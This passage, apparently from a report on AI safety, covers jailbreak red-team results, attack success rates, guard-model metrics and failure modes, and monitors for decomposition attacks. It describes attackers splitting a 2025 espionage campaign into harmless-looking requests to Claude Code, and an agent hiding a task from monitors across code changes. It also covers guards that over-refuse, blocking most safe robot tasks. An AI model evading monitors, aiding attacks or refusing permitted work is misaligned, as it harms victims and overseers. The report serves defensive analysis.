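which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. A larger share is therefore unlikely. But 0.3% of 100 million combinations is still 300,000, so the random search leaves room for a great many working attacks.

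The expert-chosen combinations are stronger evidence. They succeeded 77% of the time against Grok 4.5, compared with 6% for random ones, and 46% of the time against Gemini, compared with 2% for random ones. All 500 failed against each of the other two models. FAR.AI screened those two at a medium reasoning setting, though models are generally harder to jailbreak at higher settings.

A newer model can be safer in one domain but not in others. Grok 4.5 resisted all the expert-chosen biology attacks, including ten that had worked as universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.3, but it had at least as many weaknesses as Grok 4.3 in the other four domains.

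### Who marks the answers

FAR.AI used three automated graders, all based on the small model GPT-5.4-mini. One scored whether the answer complied with the request, a second whether it was relevant, and a third how much of the expected harmful content it contained. An answer counted as a success only if it passed all three.

FAR.AI's red-teamers checked the graders against 600 responses they had labelled by hand. The graders wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed jailbreaks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones, including a third of those in biology. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would appear to work on only 67% of them and fall short of the 75% threshold. Grading errors may therefore partly explain the absence of universal biology jailbreaks, although Timm and colleagues also found that the services blocked more biology requests outright than any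 other kind.

Missed jailbreaks are a smaller concern for the companies that did well. The red-teamers also read 100 randomly chosen responses from each of two earlier models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and counted no successful jailbreaks after a second review.

Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct. Some may have been wrong, since Anthropic found that models lost accuracy when jailbroken, but Timm and colleagues cite more recent research in which this loss disappears as models become more capable.

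### Small chances over many attempts

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. In November 2026, the figures for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon they were 5.7% and 6.2%.

Gray Swan collects its attacks through public contests. In October it relaunched them for AI agents with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

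An attacker can make many attempts. If each succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At a success rate of 1.4% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 76%, rising to 95% at a rate of 2.9%. Anthropic's red-teamers sent about one query every 32 seconds, a pace at which 100 attempts take less than an hour.

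A break in Gray Swan's test can be a single harmful answer, while FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute look for a universal jailbreak, a method that works repeatedly. Gray Swan's results therefore don't mean that an attacker could find a universal jailbreak in an hour. A model can have a measurable chance of breaking on each attempt even if thousands of tries produce no universal jailbreak.

The attempts also aren't independent, since someone who rewords a failed idea will often fail for the same reason. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one attacker in ten has an approach that works 14% of the time and the other nine have nothing that works. The average success rate is still 1.4% per attempt. But after 100 attempts each, nearly all the attackers with the working approach have succeeded and none of the others have, so the overall figure is about 10%, instead of the 76% expected if attempts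 were independent.

Gray Swan's November contest suggests that successful attacks are concentrated among a minority of people. Its 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, an average of about 1,260 each, and 2.8% of the messages broke a safeguard. If everyone had sent that many and each message had had an independent 2.8% chance of success, practically everyone would have succeeded. Only 1,179 people did, about 26%. Many of the others probably gave up after a few messages, but differences in skill would produce the same pattern. Skilled attackers who learn from each failure can also do better than this calculation predicts, because it gives every attempt the same chance of success.

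Bans can reduce the danger much more than the per-attempt rates suggest. If each failed attempt has a probability b of getting the account closed, the attacker succeeds before losing the account with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)b).

With p at 1.4% and b at 10%, the chance of success is about 12%. But an attacker who can open ten accounts has a 73% chance, so bans work well only when new accounts are hard to get. A rate limit gives monitors time to notice an attack, since 100 attempts at ten a day take ten days, but it doesn't change the chance of success in a given number of attempts. Neither Gray Swan's rates nor FAR.AI's cost formula includes the effect of closing accounts, so both may overstate the danger from a service that monitors its users well.

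### Refusing harmful requests without refusing everything

A model that refused every request would score perfectly on all the measures described so far. *Toward a safer future*, published on 1 December 2026 by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, introduces a safety index that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers. The index gives more weight to refusing harmful requests.

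Suppose a model's score is an ordinary average in which refusing harmful requests counts twice as much as answering harmless ones. A model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones scores 90, the same as a model that refuses 86% and answers 98%. The first blocks ten times as many harmless requests and the second lets through nearly three times as many harmful ones, so a buyer needs both percentages as well as the score.

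The index uses five sets of tests. Four are adapted from public ones, including Scale Labs' *Fortress*, which covers national security and public safety and tests whether safeguards prevent harmful answers while allowing helpful ones. Artificial Analysis built the fifth to check whether models still refuse when common jailbreak techniques are used.

It tests closed models through their developers' own services, with any safeguards those services have. It runs open-weight models on its own computers without safety classifiers, because an attacker could do the same. An open-weight model's score therefore doesn't apply to a service that runs the model behind a good classifier.

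The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. This makes the marking less controversial but leaves out dual-use requests, such as those from penetration testers. SecureBio's biology test, BioTIER, covers more of this dual-use area, with 542 prompts in three groups: topics that should be restricted, topics for verified researchers only, and biology that should be open to everyone.

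The result also depends on the date of the test. SecureBio found that the same model could respond differently to the same prompts on different days, and began testing models regularly. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows mostly stable scores between 6 October and 5 November, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. A user would notice a change that large, but a safety report published at the model's launch would not include it.

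Scores can also shift within a conversation. Some of FAR.AI's building blocks work by changing what the model reads before the harmful request. FAR.AI sent its attacks straight to the model and didn't test agents. An agent that has spent hours reading files and using tools has far more in its context, so a test on short exchanges doesn't show how it would respond.

### Known attacks and attackers who adapt

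A static test runs a fixed set of attacks, whatever the model answers. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it. Leaderboards use static tests because they need few resources, are repeatable and use the same attacks on every model. But a developer can easily improve its score on a static test without improving its safeguards much. Anthropic's repair after the Amazon report, for example, would score almost perfectly on a test that contained only Amazon's technique.

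A list of test attacks goes out of date even without deliberate tuning, because companies patch widely shared attacks and attackers move on to others. A low success rate on last year's attacks may show only that the developer already knew about the same published attacks as the tester.

Many defences that did well against fixed sets of attacks have failed against attacks adapted to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got past twelve published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original tests of most had found attack success rates near zero. In February 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute reported that an automated attack had found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which were among the best defences in use.

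FAR.AI rewrites published techniques and combines them at random, which makes it harder for a developer to simply memorise the list. But it deliberately excludes adaptive attacks, which are more complex and often cost more, and plans to cover them in later versions. An attacker who can adjust to what works would probably need less effort than FAR.AI reports.

Testing against lists of known attacks is still a good way to find neglected safeguards. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (May 2026) reported that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so showing that its safeguards had failed did not require an adaptive attack. Low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested.

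### What a pass would prove

FAR.AI turned its test into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a developer must use reasonable, up-to-date defences so that no known or easily found version of the listed jailbreaks reliably gets usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The standard relies only on defences that are publicly described and already in use at other companies. Timm and colleagues recommend monitoring the model's reasoning and internal activations, filtering both requests and answers, and training the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's. They also recommend testing combinations of attacks, because jailbreaks often work better together than alone.

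If a model fails the standard, someone with public techniques and a few hundred dollars can probably break it, and other companies already know how to prevent this. Governments could refuse to buy such models, as FAR.AI suggests, or test them more closely.

Passing a test of known attacks is much less informative than failing one. Suppose that, of 100 models, 40 break under known attacks, 50 break only under adaptive ones and 10 resist both. Sixty models pass, but an adaptive attacker can break 50 of them. The test filters out the weakest models but can't show which of the remaining 60 would resist an adaptive attack. One model that held, GPT-5.6 Sol, has already been broken. Gleave reports that someone found a universal jailbreak that got it to help with cyberattacks.

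Results from later tests will be harder to interpret. Before publishing its report, FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted version so that they could improve their safeguards. This was responsible, but the companies can now train against the attacks they have seen. FAR.AI says it withheld some attacks, and results on those would be better evidence of general improvement than results on the ones it shared.

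The standard also doesn't measure how much legitimate work a model refuses. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in July, before Anthropic loosened the model's very broad biology block, so the result doesn't show how well the newer safeguards resist the same attacks.

Even so, the test is good evidence that investing in safeguards makes models harder to jailbreak. The same 1,500 combinations produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks for two models and none for the other two, whose developers had been improving layered defences for more than a year. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, had until recently been fairly pessimistic about whether such defences could work, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. But attackers can choose their model. Someone who gives up on GPT-5.6 Sol can try Grok 4.5, so for any harmful task that both models can do, the public has only the protection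 of the weaker safeguards.

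## Guard models measured as software components

A company that builds a product on another company's model often adds its own guard model, a classifier that it can install or replace like other software. An engineer choosing one needs to know its error rate, delay and price, what changes between versions, and what happens when it fails. Researchers published many guard models in 2026. Their papers cover errors and delay in detail, but the headline figures are easy to misread.

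### Recall, precision and F1

Recall is the share of harmful requests that a guard flags. Precision is the share of flagged requests that really are harmful. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A guard that flags 900 of 1,000 harmful requests and 20 of 1,000 harmless ones has a recall of 90%, a precision of 97.8% (900 of the 920 flagged requests) and an F1 of 93.8%. A guard that flagged everything in this test would have perfect recall but an F1 of 67%.

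A guard model can score a higher F1 and still miss more harmful requests. Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models, has a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe, and the operator decides how to treat it. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested one version both ways. Counting controversial requests as unsafe gave an F1 of 76.5% and a recall of 94.9%. Counting them as safe raised F1 to 83.7% but cut recall to 78.0%, so the model missed more than four times as many harmful requests.

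Liu and colleagues' own guard, also called REALGUARD, is meant to keep the benefits of reasoning without the delay. Some guards write out a rationale before giving a verdict, which takes time because the model generates it token by token. REALGUARD instead feeds its internal state back into itself for up to six rounds and produces no text until the verdict. The largest version, with eight billion parameters, averages 1.6 rounds, whereas GuardReasoner, the guard it was built from, writes about 269 tokens of reasoning.

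On nearly 7,000 requests from six public test sets, the largest REALGUARD model had an F1 of 82.8%, against 81.0% for GuardReasoner of the same size. It took 57 milliseconds per decision, while GuardReasoner took 792. The two smaller REALGUARD models took 27 and 49. The gain in speed is much clearer than the gain in accuracy. REALGUARD's recall was slightly lower than GuardReasoner's, at 88.3% against 89.6%, so its higher F1 came from fewer false alarms. On a separate set of 3,095 adversarial examples, the largest REALGUARD model scored 92.6% and GuardReasoner 93.6%.

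*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes ARBITER, which writes the best case that a request is innocent and the best case that it is harmful, then compares them. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), by the same researchers, describes LR-GUARD, which replaces the written cases with internal representations that the model processes in one pass. They tested both on WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts outside the guards' training data. ARBITER caught 96.2% of the harmful prompts and flagged 7.6% of the harmless ones. LR-GUARD caught 96.7% and flagged 9.1%.

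The published rates are consistent with a test set of 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts, in which case the difference in false positives is three prompts. The test may also be easier than it sounds, because several people who built WildJailbreak also built WildGuardMix, the dataset these guards learned from. On another dataset, AEGIS 2.0, LR-GUARD flagged 40% of harmless prompts, compared with 6% on WildGuardMix. Part of the increase may reflect different definitions of harm, but a company that installs the guard will also have its own definition. All these tests use fixed prompts rather than attacks that adapt to the guard.

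### When almost every request is harmless

ARBITER and LR-GUARD both had a precision above 99% on WildJailbreak, mainly because nine in ten of its prompts are harmful. Real traffic is mostly harmless. A service might handle 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. A guard that catches 95% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would raise 95 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, a precision of about 0.9%.

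If π is the harmful share of traffic, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, uses this formula and advises operators to set thresholds from their own base rate. For half the alarms in the example to be true, the guard could flag only about one in 105,000 harmless exchanges. Current guards flag far more. *PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, reports that its guard, also called PGuard, flagged between 3.7% and 5.1% of harmless real-world queries. At those rates, the service in the example would have 370,000 to 505,000 false alarms a day.

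Operators rarely know the base rate π precisely. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which covers defences against fraudulent calls, therefore recommends reporting precision for a range of base rates. In its example, a defence that stops 90% of attacks and interrupts 1% of honest calls has a precision of 47.6% if one call in 100 is an attack, but 8.3% if one in 1,000 is.

Low precision matters more for some responses to an alarm than for others. Interrupting 10,000 harmless exchanges out of 10 million may be acceptable if users can rephrase. Suspending accounts based on the same alarms would be indefensible, because about 99% of them are false. Having a person review every alarm for two minutes would occupy 42 people full-time. If another automatic check kept 95% of the true alarms and cleared 99% of the false ones, about 190 alarms would remain, about 90 of them true, and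 one person could review them all in a day.

A small test can't show that a guard has a false-positive rate as low as 0.1%. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports 0.42%, but that is one error on 238 harmless prompts. The true rate could plausibly be from 0.01% to 2.3%, which would mean between 1,000 and 230,000 false alarms a day in the example. When a guard flags none of n harmless prompts, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below roughly 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 harmless prompts with no errors.

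The choice of harmless prompts also affects the measured false positive rate. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) describes setting a probe's threshold on harmless prompts that contain alarming words. At that threshold, the probe flagged 59% of harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks, while the model refused only 4% of them.

### Delay and price

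A cascade of guards has an average delay of

average = d₁ + e·d₂,

where d₁ is the delay of the fast guard, d₂ that of the slow one and e the share of traffic that reaches the slow one. This has the same form as the compute cost of Anthropic's cascade. If REALGUARD checks everything and passes 5% to GuardReasoner, the average is 56.8 + 0.05 × 792, or about 96 milliseconds. But nobody waits 96 milliseconds. Nineteen users in 20 wait 57, and the other waits about 850.

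A common performance target can miss those long waits. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that Uber uses for its customer-facing agents, with a target of finishing 90% of checks within 100 milliseconds. The cascade in the example would easily meet that target. However, if escalations were independent, an agent that triggered a check at each of 20 steps would have a 64% chance of at least one long wait. In practice, escalations would cluster on people who work with suspicious-looking subjects, so a security analyst might wait 850 milliseconds on almost every check.

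The example treats published delays as the time one user waits, but many papers instead divide the time for a whole batch of inputs by the number of inputs. A graphics processor (GPU) works more efficiently on a batch than on one input at a time. Islam and colleagues timed both their guards on the same type of GPU, an Nvidia H100. The last two columns below follow from their measurements.

| Guard | One input at a time | Batches of 50, time per input | Time for a whole batch | GPUs for 10 million checks a day |
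|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARBITER | 9,821 ms | 664 ms | 33 s | 77 |
| LR-GUARD | 505 ms | 61 ms | 3 s | 8 |

LR-GUARD takes 61 milliseconds per input, but a user whose request is in a batch of 50 waits about three seconds for the whole batch to finish. The time per input is still useful for estimating price because it gives the number of requests a GPU can handle. The last column assumes even traffic, so a real service would need spare capacity for busy hours.

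Liu and colleagues measured REALGUARD's latency in batches of eight and don't name the GPU. If they divided the batch time by eight, a full batch takes about 455 milliseconds, and so does each request in it. Their paper gives 59 milliseconds for another guard, CoLaGuard-8B, while Islam and colleagues cite 342 milliseconds from CoLaGuard's developers. Small differences within one paper can also be misleading. The large REALGUARD took 68 milliseconds without its internal reasoning rounds, longer than the full version, although it had less to compute.

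Papers also differ in what they count as a finished check. LR-GUARD takes 70 milliseconds to return only a verdict for one input, but 505 milliseconds if it must also list the words that made the request unsafe. A buyer should therefore time each candidate on the intended hardware, with realistic traffic and the output the product needs.

A strict limit on delay can reduce security. Uber's engineers found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't reliably answer within 100 milliseconds, because each request had to travel to an outside server. The fastest model they could run themselves had a median time of 81 milliseconds but approved only 49% to 67% of harmless requests. The one they deployed took 95 milliseconds and approved at least 99%. It let through 15% of a general set of attacks, compared with 7% for a slower model that took 150 milliseconds.

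When speed matters less, a company can use a general-purpose model as the guard and give it a written policy. *SafePyramid* (2026) found that some leading models scored similarly in this role but had very different costs.

### Checking before, during or after the answer

A check before generation can block a harmful request before the main model spends computation on answering it. It also delays every harmless answer, unless the guard runs alongside the main model and the system holds back the text until the check finishes. The delay may matter little if the main model is slow. In *An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026), the 95th-percentile time was 118 milliseconds for guard checks and more than four seconds for the main model.

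A check after generation can use the whole answer, but the user has to wait for the result or read unchecked text. Checking during generation, as Anthropic's classifiers do, avoids much of this problem. Like Anthropic's probes, PGuard uses the guarded model's internal activations, and it added only 0.8% to 2.3% to the running time of a large model. Of the unsafe answers it detected, it flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of the text. That figure excludes the answers it missed, and some of the early flags probably depend more on the request than on the few words generated by then.

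The timing of a check has physical consequences for robots. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six guards on a simulated household robot, using 300 safe instructions and 300 unsafe ones disguised with five published jailbreak methods. The results for two of the guards show how widely the designs differed.

| Guard | Attacks that ended in harm | Safe instructions blocked | Safe tasks completed | Running time (no guard = 1) |
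|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | – | 64.8% | 1.00 |
| AgentSpec | 35.6% | 3.4% | 63.8% | 1.03 |
| RoboSafe | 5.8% | 91.0% | 11.3% | 4.45 |

AgentSpec applies fixed rules to each action. It took almost no time and barely lowered task completion, but it prevented only about a quarter of the harm. RoboSafe prevented most of the harm but made the robot nearly useless. RoboGuard and MADRA more than doubled the running time. No guard was best on all five of the benchmark's measures, which also include how often an attack passed without any intervention. The running times understate the delay added by guards that block many tasks, because a blocked task ends early.

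Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision could check either the instruction or the finished plan. Checking the instruction stopped attacks after 2% to 6% of the time the unguarded robot would have taken. Checking the plan took 30% to 88% of that time, because the robot had to plan first. The plan gave the guard more detail but also more content that could trigger a block, and the guard blocked 21.7% of safe instructions at that stage, compared with 2.7% before planning. AgentSpec and RoboSafe check each action just before the robot performs it, so the robot may already have carried out part of a harmful task when they intervene.

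### When the guard gives no verdict

An overloaded or broken guard may not return a result within the time the system allows. The surrounding software must then either block the request (failing closed) or let it through unchecked (failing open).

Suppose the guard times out on 0.1% of the 10 million daily exchanges. Failing closed blocks another 10,000 or so harmless exchanges, about as many as the guard's false positives. Failing open leaves an average of 0.1 harmful exchanges a day unchecked, compared with the five that the guard already misses. Failing open therefore looks clearly better if timeouts happen at random. But if the guard fails open during an hour-long outage, about 417,000 exchanges go unchecked, and an attacker who noticed the outage could send all their harmful requests during that hour.

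The choice between failing open and failing closed should therefore depend on the harm one missed request could do. A recipe assistant can reasonably fail open, while an agent that can move money should fail closed. Intermediate options include using a simpler backup guard, switching to a less capable model or answering without access to tools. Even stopping can be dangerous for a robot that has just turned on a stove.

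Some of this decision may fall to developers who use a cloud service. Microsoft's *azure open ai content filtering* advises them to check that the filter's result contains no error object. This advice implies that the filter can fail to complete a check, so their code needs a rule for that case.

An inactive guard, as Anthropic's biology classifiers were on some contractor chats, may not produce any errors. An operator can catch this failure by regularly sending a test request that the guard should always flag. A sudden fall in alarms is another sign. A guard that normally raises 10,000 alarms a day averages about 420 an hour, so an hour with none deserves immediate attention.

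### Retesting after every change

Regression testing means rerunning old tests after a change to check that nothing has become worse. A guard needs regression testing whenever the guard, its threshold or the model it protects is updated. PGuard's developers calibrate separate thresholds for each guarded model. In the robot benchmark, MADRA failed to intervene in 22% of attacks when GPT-4o planned the robot's actions, but in 48% when DeepSeek-V3.2 did. Wang and colleagues suggest that the attacks took a different form with the new planner, since some attack methods adapt to the planner.

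Guards also need new tests when they are put to new uses. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) examined guards whose thresholds had been set on ordinary chat, and reset those thresholds using 71 harmless robot instructions. Even when the guards were allowed to wrongly flag seven of the 71, they missed between 13% and 62% of instructions whose harm was only implied.

Pal and colleagues gave their guard a list of permitted uses, then tried adding a list of forbidden ones. The guard caught slightly more bad requests, but its false positive rate rose from 3.6% to 8.2% and its overall accuracy fell. Uber has to revise the permitted list when an agent gains new tools, or the guard will block requests the agent can now handle. To find such gaps, the company first runs the guard in shadow mode, recording its decisions on real traffic without enforcing them. An operator replacing an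 existing guard should keep the old one active during this period.

Overall scores can hide new failures. If an old guard catches 950 of 1,000 harmful requests and a new one catches 960, the new one may catch 30 that the old one missed and miss 20 that the old one caught. Those 20 could include an attack that people are using now. Comparing the two guards' decisions case by case would reveal them, and the test set should include every past failure and every harmless request that users complained was blocked. When results get worse, it helps to change one part at a time. On a Microsoft support forum, a reply to a user with too many false positives suggested trying older versions of the model and a separate filter at its lowest threshold.

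The cost of retraining affects how often a company can fix its guard. One training run for the large REALGUARD model takes about 120 GPU-hours, not counting data preparation. ARBITER's developers train a small set of added parameters and leave the rest of the model unchanged, partly because full retraining makes responding to new threats expensive.

### Recording the reason for a block

A user who appeals against a block, or an engineer investigating one, needs to know what caused it. ARBITER lists the exact words in a request that it treats as evidence of harm. If a guard blocks a question about "killing" a computer process and the log gives that word as the reason, a reviewer can recognise the mistake at once. An engineer can also test the evidence by deleting the listed words and seeing whether the guard still classifies the request as unsafe. Islam and colleagues used this test to check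 that ARBITER's decisions depend on the words it lists.

Longer explanations are less dependable. Two people reviewed 200 of ARBITER's written deliberations and found that about 15% supported a different verdict from the one the guard gave. REALGUARD writes an explanation only on request, which adds about 245 milliseconds for the large version, and an AI evaluator judged 88% of that version's explanations acceptable. But an explanation can also support a wrong decision. In one published example, the guard approved an answer claiming that a potentially lethal heart drug was not fatal, and its explanation described the answer as factual.

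The log should therefore also record what is needed to reproduce the decision: the request, the guard's score and threshold, the versions of the guard and the model, and whether the check finished in time. These records can contain sensitive text, so they need access limits and a deletion date. Until they are deleted, an engineer can rerun a disputed request on the next version and check whether the mistake is fixed.

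## A spying campaign split into harmless-looking requests

In 2025 a group of spies got past the safeguards on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by splitting their work into harmless-looking requests. The case led to a long argument about how much customer activity AI companies need to remember.

### The campaign of September 2025

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company detected the operation in mid-September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

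The attackers divided the work into pieces that each looked legitimate, and gave Claude a false account of their purpose.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as breaking into a system or deciding which data to take. Anthropic based the estimate on the pace and volume of activity, which reached several operations per second, but didn't define a unit of work. In its two worked examples, Claude worked for one to six hours and a person for two to 20 minutes. Measured by time, the person's share could be about 1% to 14%. Claude also made mistakes. It reported stolen passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery, so the attackers had to check its results.

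The sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect the campaign. Over the next ten days, it traced the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It then improved its cybersecurity classifiers and began building early-warning systems for attacks that agents carry out largely on their own. Anthropic hasn't published how long the group had been active before it was detected, so the case is evidence that monitoring over time can stop a campaign, but not that it does so quickly.

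### Thin evidence and later cases

Critics objected that nobody outside Anthropic could check this account. The company named no victims and published none of the technical traces, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, that security firms normally release so others can search their systems for the same intruder. It also didn't explain how it had linked the group to the Chinese state.

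Some of the missing traces would have been of limited use, because the attackers relied mostly on open-source security tools, whose file fingerprints would also turn up on honest testers' computers. But internet addresses would have helped defenders, and an accusation against a government needs supporting evidence. Anthropic's description of what Claude did is better supported, because the company had the logs, but outsiders can't check them.

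*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) later compared the group with other attackers. Its authors work at Anthropic, so it isn't independent confirmation. The study covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100 but used only 30 recognised attack techniques. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many, and several low-risk accounts used more. GTG-1002 differed in how it had Claude chain the techniques together. A monitor that counts suspicious techniques would therefore have ranked it among much less dangerous users. Anthropic says it is developing signals for the chaining itself, such as an agent carrying out many steps without human direction.

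Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that the same way of working has since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. In another case, criminals stole a business customer's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

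The evidence is easier to check than it was for GTG-1002, because this time Anthropic published technical traces and Microsoft had already described one of the Russian group's methods in July. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, notes that Anthropic still gave no figures for the overall scale of misuse. Anthropic published a selection of the most notable cases, which can't show how common such campaigns are or what share of them the company catches.

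### Why a monitor needs memory

A monitor without memory scores each request separately. Suppose it flags 0.1% of ordinary requests, and flags the pieces of an attacker's campaign at the same rate because they look just as ordinary. If the flags are independent, 50 pieces have a 4.9% chance of raising at least one alarm, the same as 50 innocent requests. An alarm therefore doesn't help the company tell the attacker from an innocent user, and a stricter threshold raises both chances equally.

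Real pieces often look slightly more suspicious than ordinary requests, and a monitor with memory can add up these weak signals. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that suspicion scores follow a bell curve and that the pieces of an attack score 0.3 standard deviations higher on average than innocent requests. When the monitor adds the scores of n requests, the gap between attack and innocence grows in proportion to n, but the random variation grows only in proportion to √n. Measured in standard deviations of the total, the gap is therefore

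separation = 0.3√n.

The separation is 0.3 for a single piece and about 2.1 for 50 pieces. The table shows how often the monitor would catch the attack with each way of grouping the pieces. In each row, the threshold is set so that 50 innocent requests grouped the same way cause a false alarm 1% of the time.

| How the monitor groups the 50 pieces | Chance of catching the attack |
|---|---|
| Each piece separately (no memory) | 3% |
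| Ten groups of five | 8% |
| Two groups of 25 | 26% |
| One group of 50 | 42% |

Most of the benefit disappears if the monitor doesn't know which requests belong together. A monitor that remembers one conversation can link the requests within it, one that remembers an account can link requests across that account's conversations, and one that compares accounts may be able to link requests spread across several of them.

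The simplest way to use memory is to add up the requests' scores. A language model that reads the requests together may also detect a purpose that isn't apparent from any one of them, even if each score is ordinary.

### Rereading the conversation

Chen, Joshi and colleagues proposed a monitor that works this way in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025). As the conversation grows, a language model repeatedly judges whether the tasks so far add up to a harmful goal. The researchers also built a collection of harmful tasks split into pieces, and found that mixing in unrelated harmless requests made the goal harder to recognise.

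Pramod and colleagues turned 582 of these tasks into full conversations with an agent and tested the idea again. With false positives limited to 10% of harmless conversations, a monitor that was given only the agent's latest message caught 78.4% of the split tasks, partly because the agent often did something plainly harmful before the final step. A monitor that reread the whole conversation caught 95.6%, which cut the number of missed attacks by about four fifths.

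However, the rereading monitor usually raised the alarm too soon. At best, its first alarm came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the task in 16.6% of cases. It was often triggered by the user's message just before the agent did anything harmful. A version that read the same conversation but judged only the agent's actions caught nearly as many attacks (94.3%), and up to 43.3% of its first alarms fell in that window. The best design, in which one model picks out relevant quotations and another scores them, reached 49.5%.

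An alarm one message early may be acceptable, since it stops the attack before any harm. Other alarms came during preparatory steps that weren't harmful in themselves, when an interruption is harder to justify. On most of the models tested, the action-judging monitors also flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the agent had refused the first harmful step. These are false alarms for a monitor meant to stop the agent, but a refused harmful request is useful evidence for one that builds up a history of the account.

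Rereading also takes a lot of computation. If all messages are the same length, a monitor that rereads everything after each of n messages processes

n(n + 1)/2

messages in total. For a conversation of 70 messages that comes to 2,485, about 35 times as many as reading each message once. Keeping the processed text in memory, as Claude's self-assessments do, avoids most of the repetition. If the monitor must approve each step, a conversation with 35 agent actions also includes 35 waits.

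Showing a monitor more text doesn't always improve its results. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent spread a hidden task over several software changes. Only a monitor that kept a running record of suspicion caught the task, while those that were just given more history missed it. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested another implementation, which flagged clean conversations slightly more often than successful jailbreaks.

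### Grouping requests across accounts

A monitor that follows one conversation or account misses what the attacker does in another. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a successor that compares activity across accounts in real time. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. The system then converts the conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups it with similar conversations from other users. If one request looks suspicious enough, or a group contains several moderately suspicious conversations from different sessions, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether to refuse the request.

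The system compares a new conversation with one summary for each group, because comparing it with every earlier conversation would be too slow for a busy service. The work therefore grows with the number of groups. About 99% of requests took barely longer than they would with an ordinary monitor, and the rest had to wait for the language model's review.

Brown and colleagues tested the system on simulated traffic, hiding the pieces of split-up hacking tasks among ordinary conversations with coding agents and chatbots. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

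| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Groups across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Groups across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Grouping helped at both scales, but both monitors did worse when the attacks were rarer. In a stream with 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 1.47% means that about 400 harmless conversations get a refusal. Harmful conversations are a much smaller share of the traffic on a real service.

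The system also caught campaigns about 30% earlier. At the larger scale, the slowest detections came after about 25 harmful steps instead of 37. An attacker can do a lot of damage in 25 steps, so the monitor reduces the harm of a split attack but doesn't reliably prevent it.

Six red-teamers then attacked the monitor for two months, knowing fully how it worked. They found that it could split one attack across neighbouring groups, and that ambiguous conversations stayed in its memory long enough to cause false alarms. Brown and colleagues changed the system to compare each request with several related groups and to remove duplicates. Unexpectedly, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people who develop a jailbreak try variants of it in many sessions, and the variants end up in the same group.

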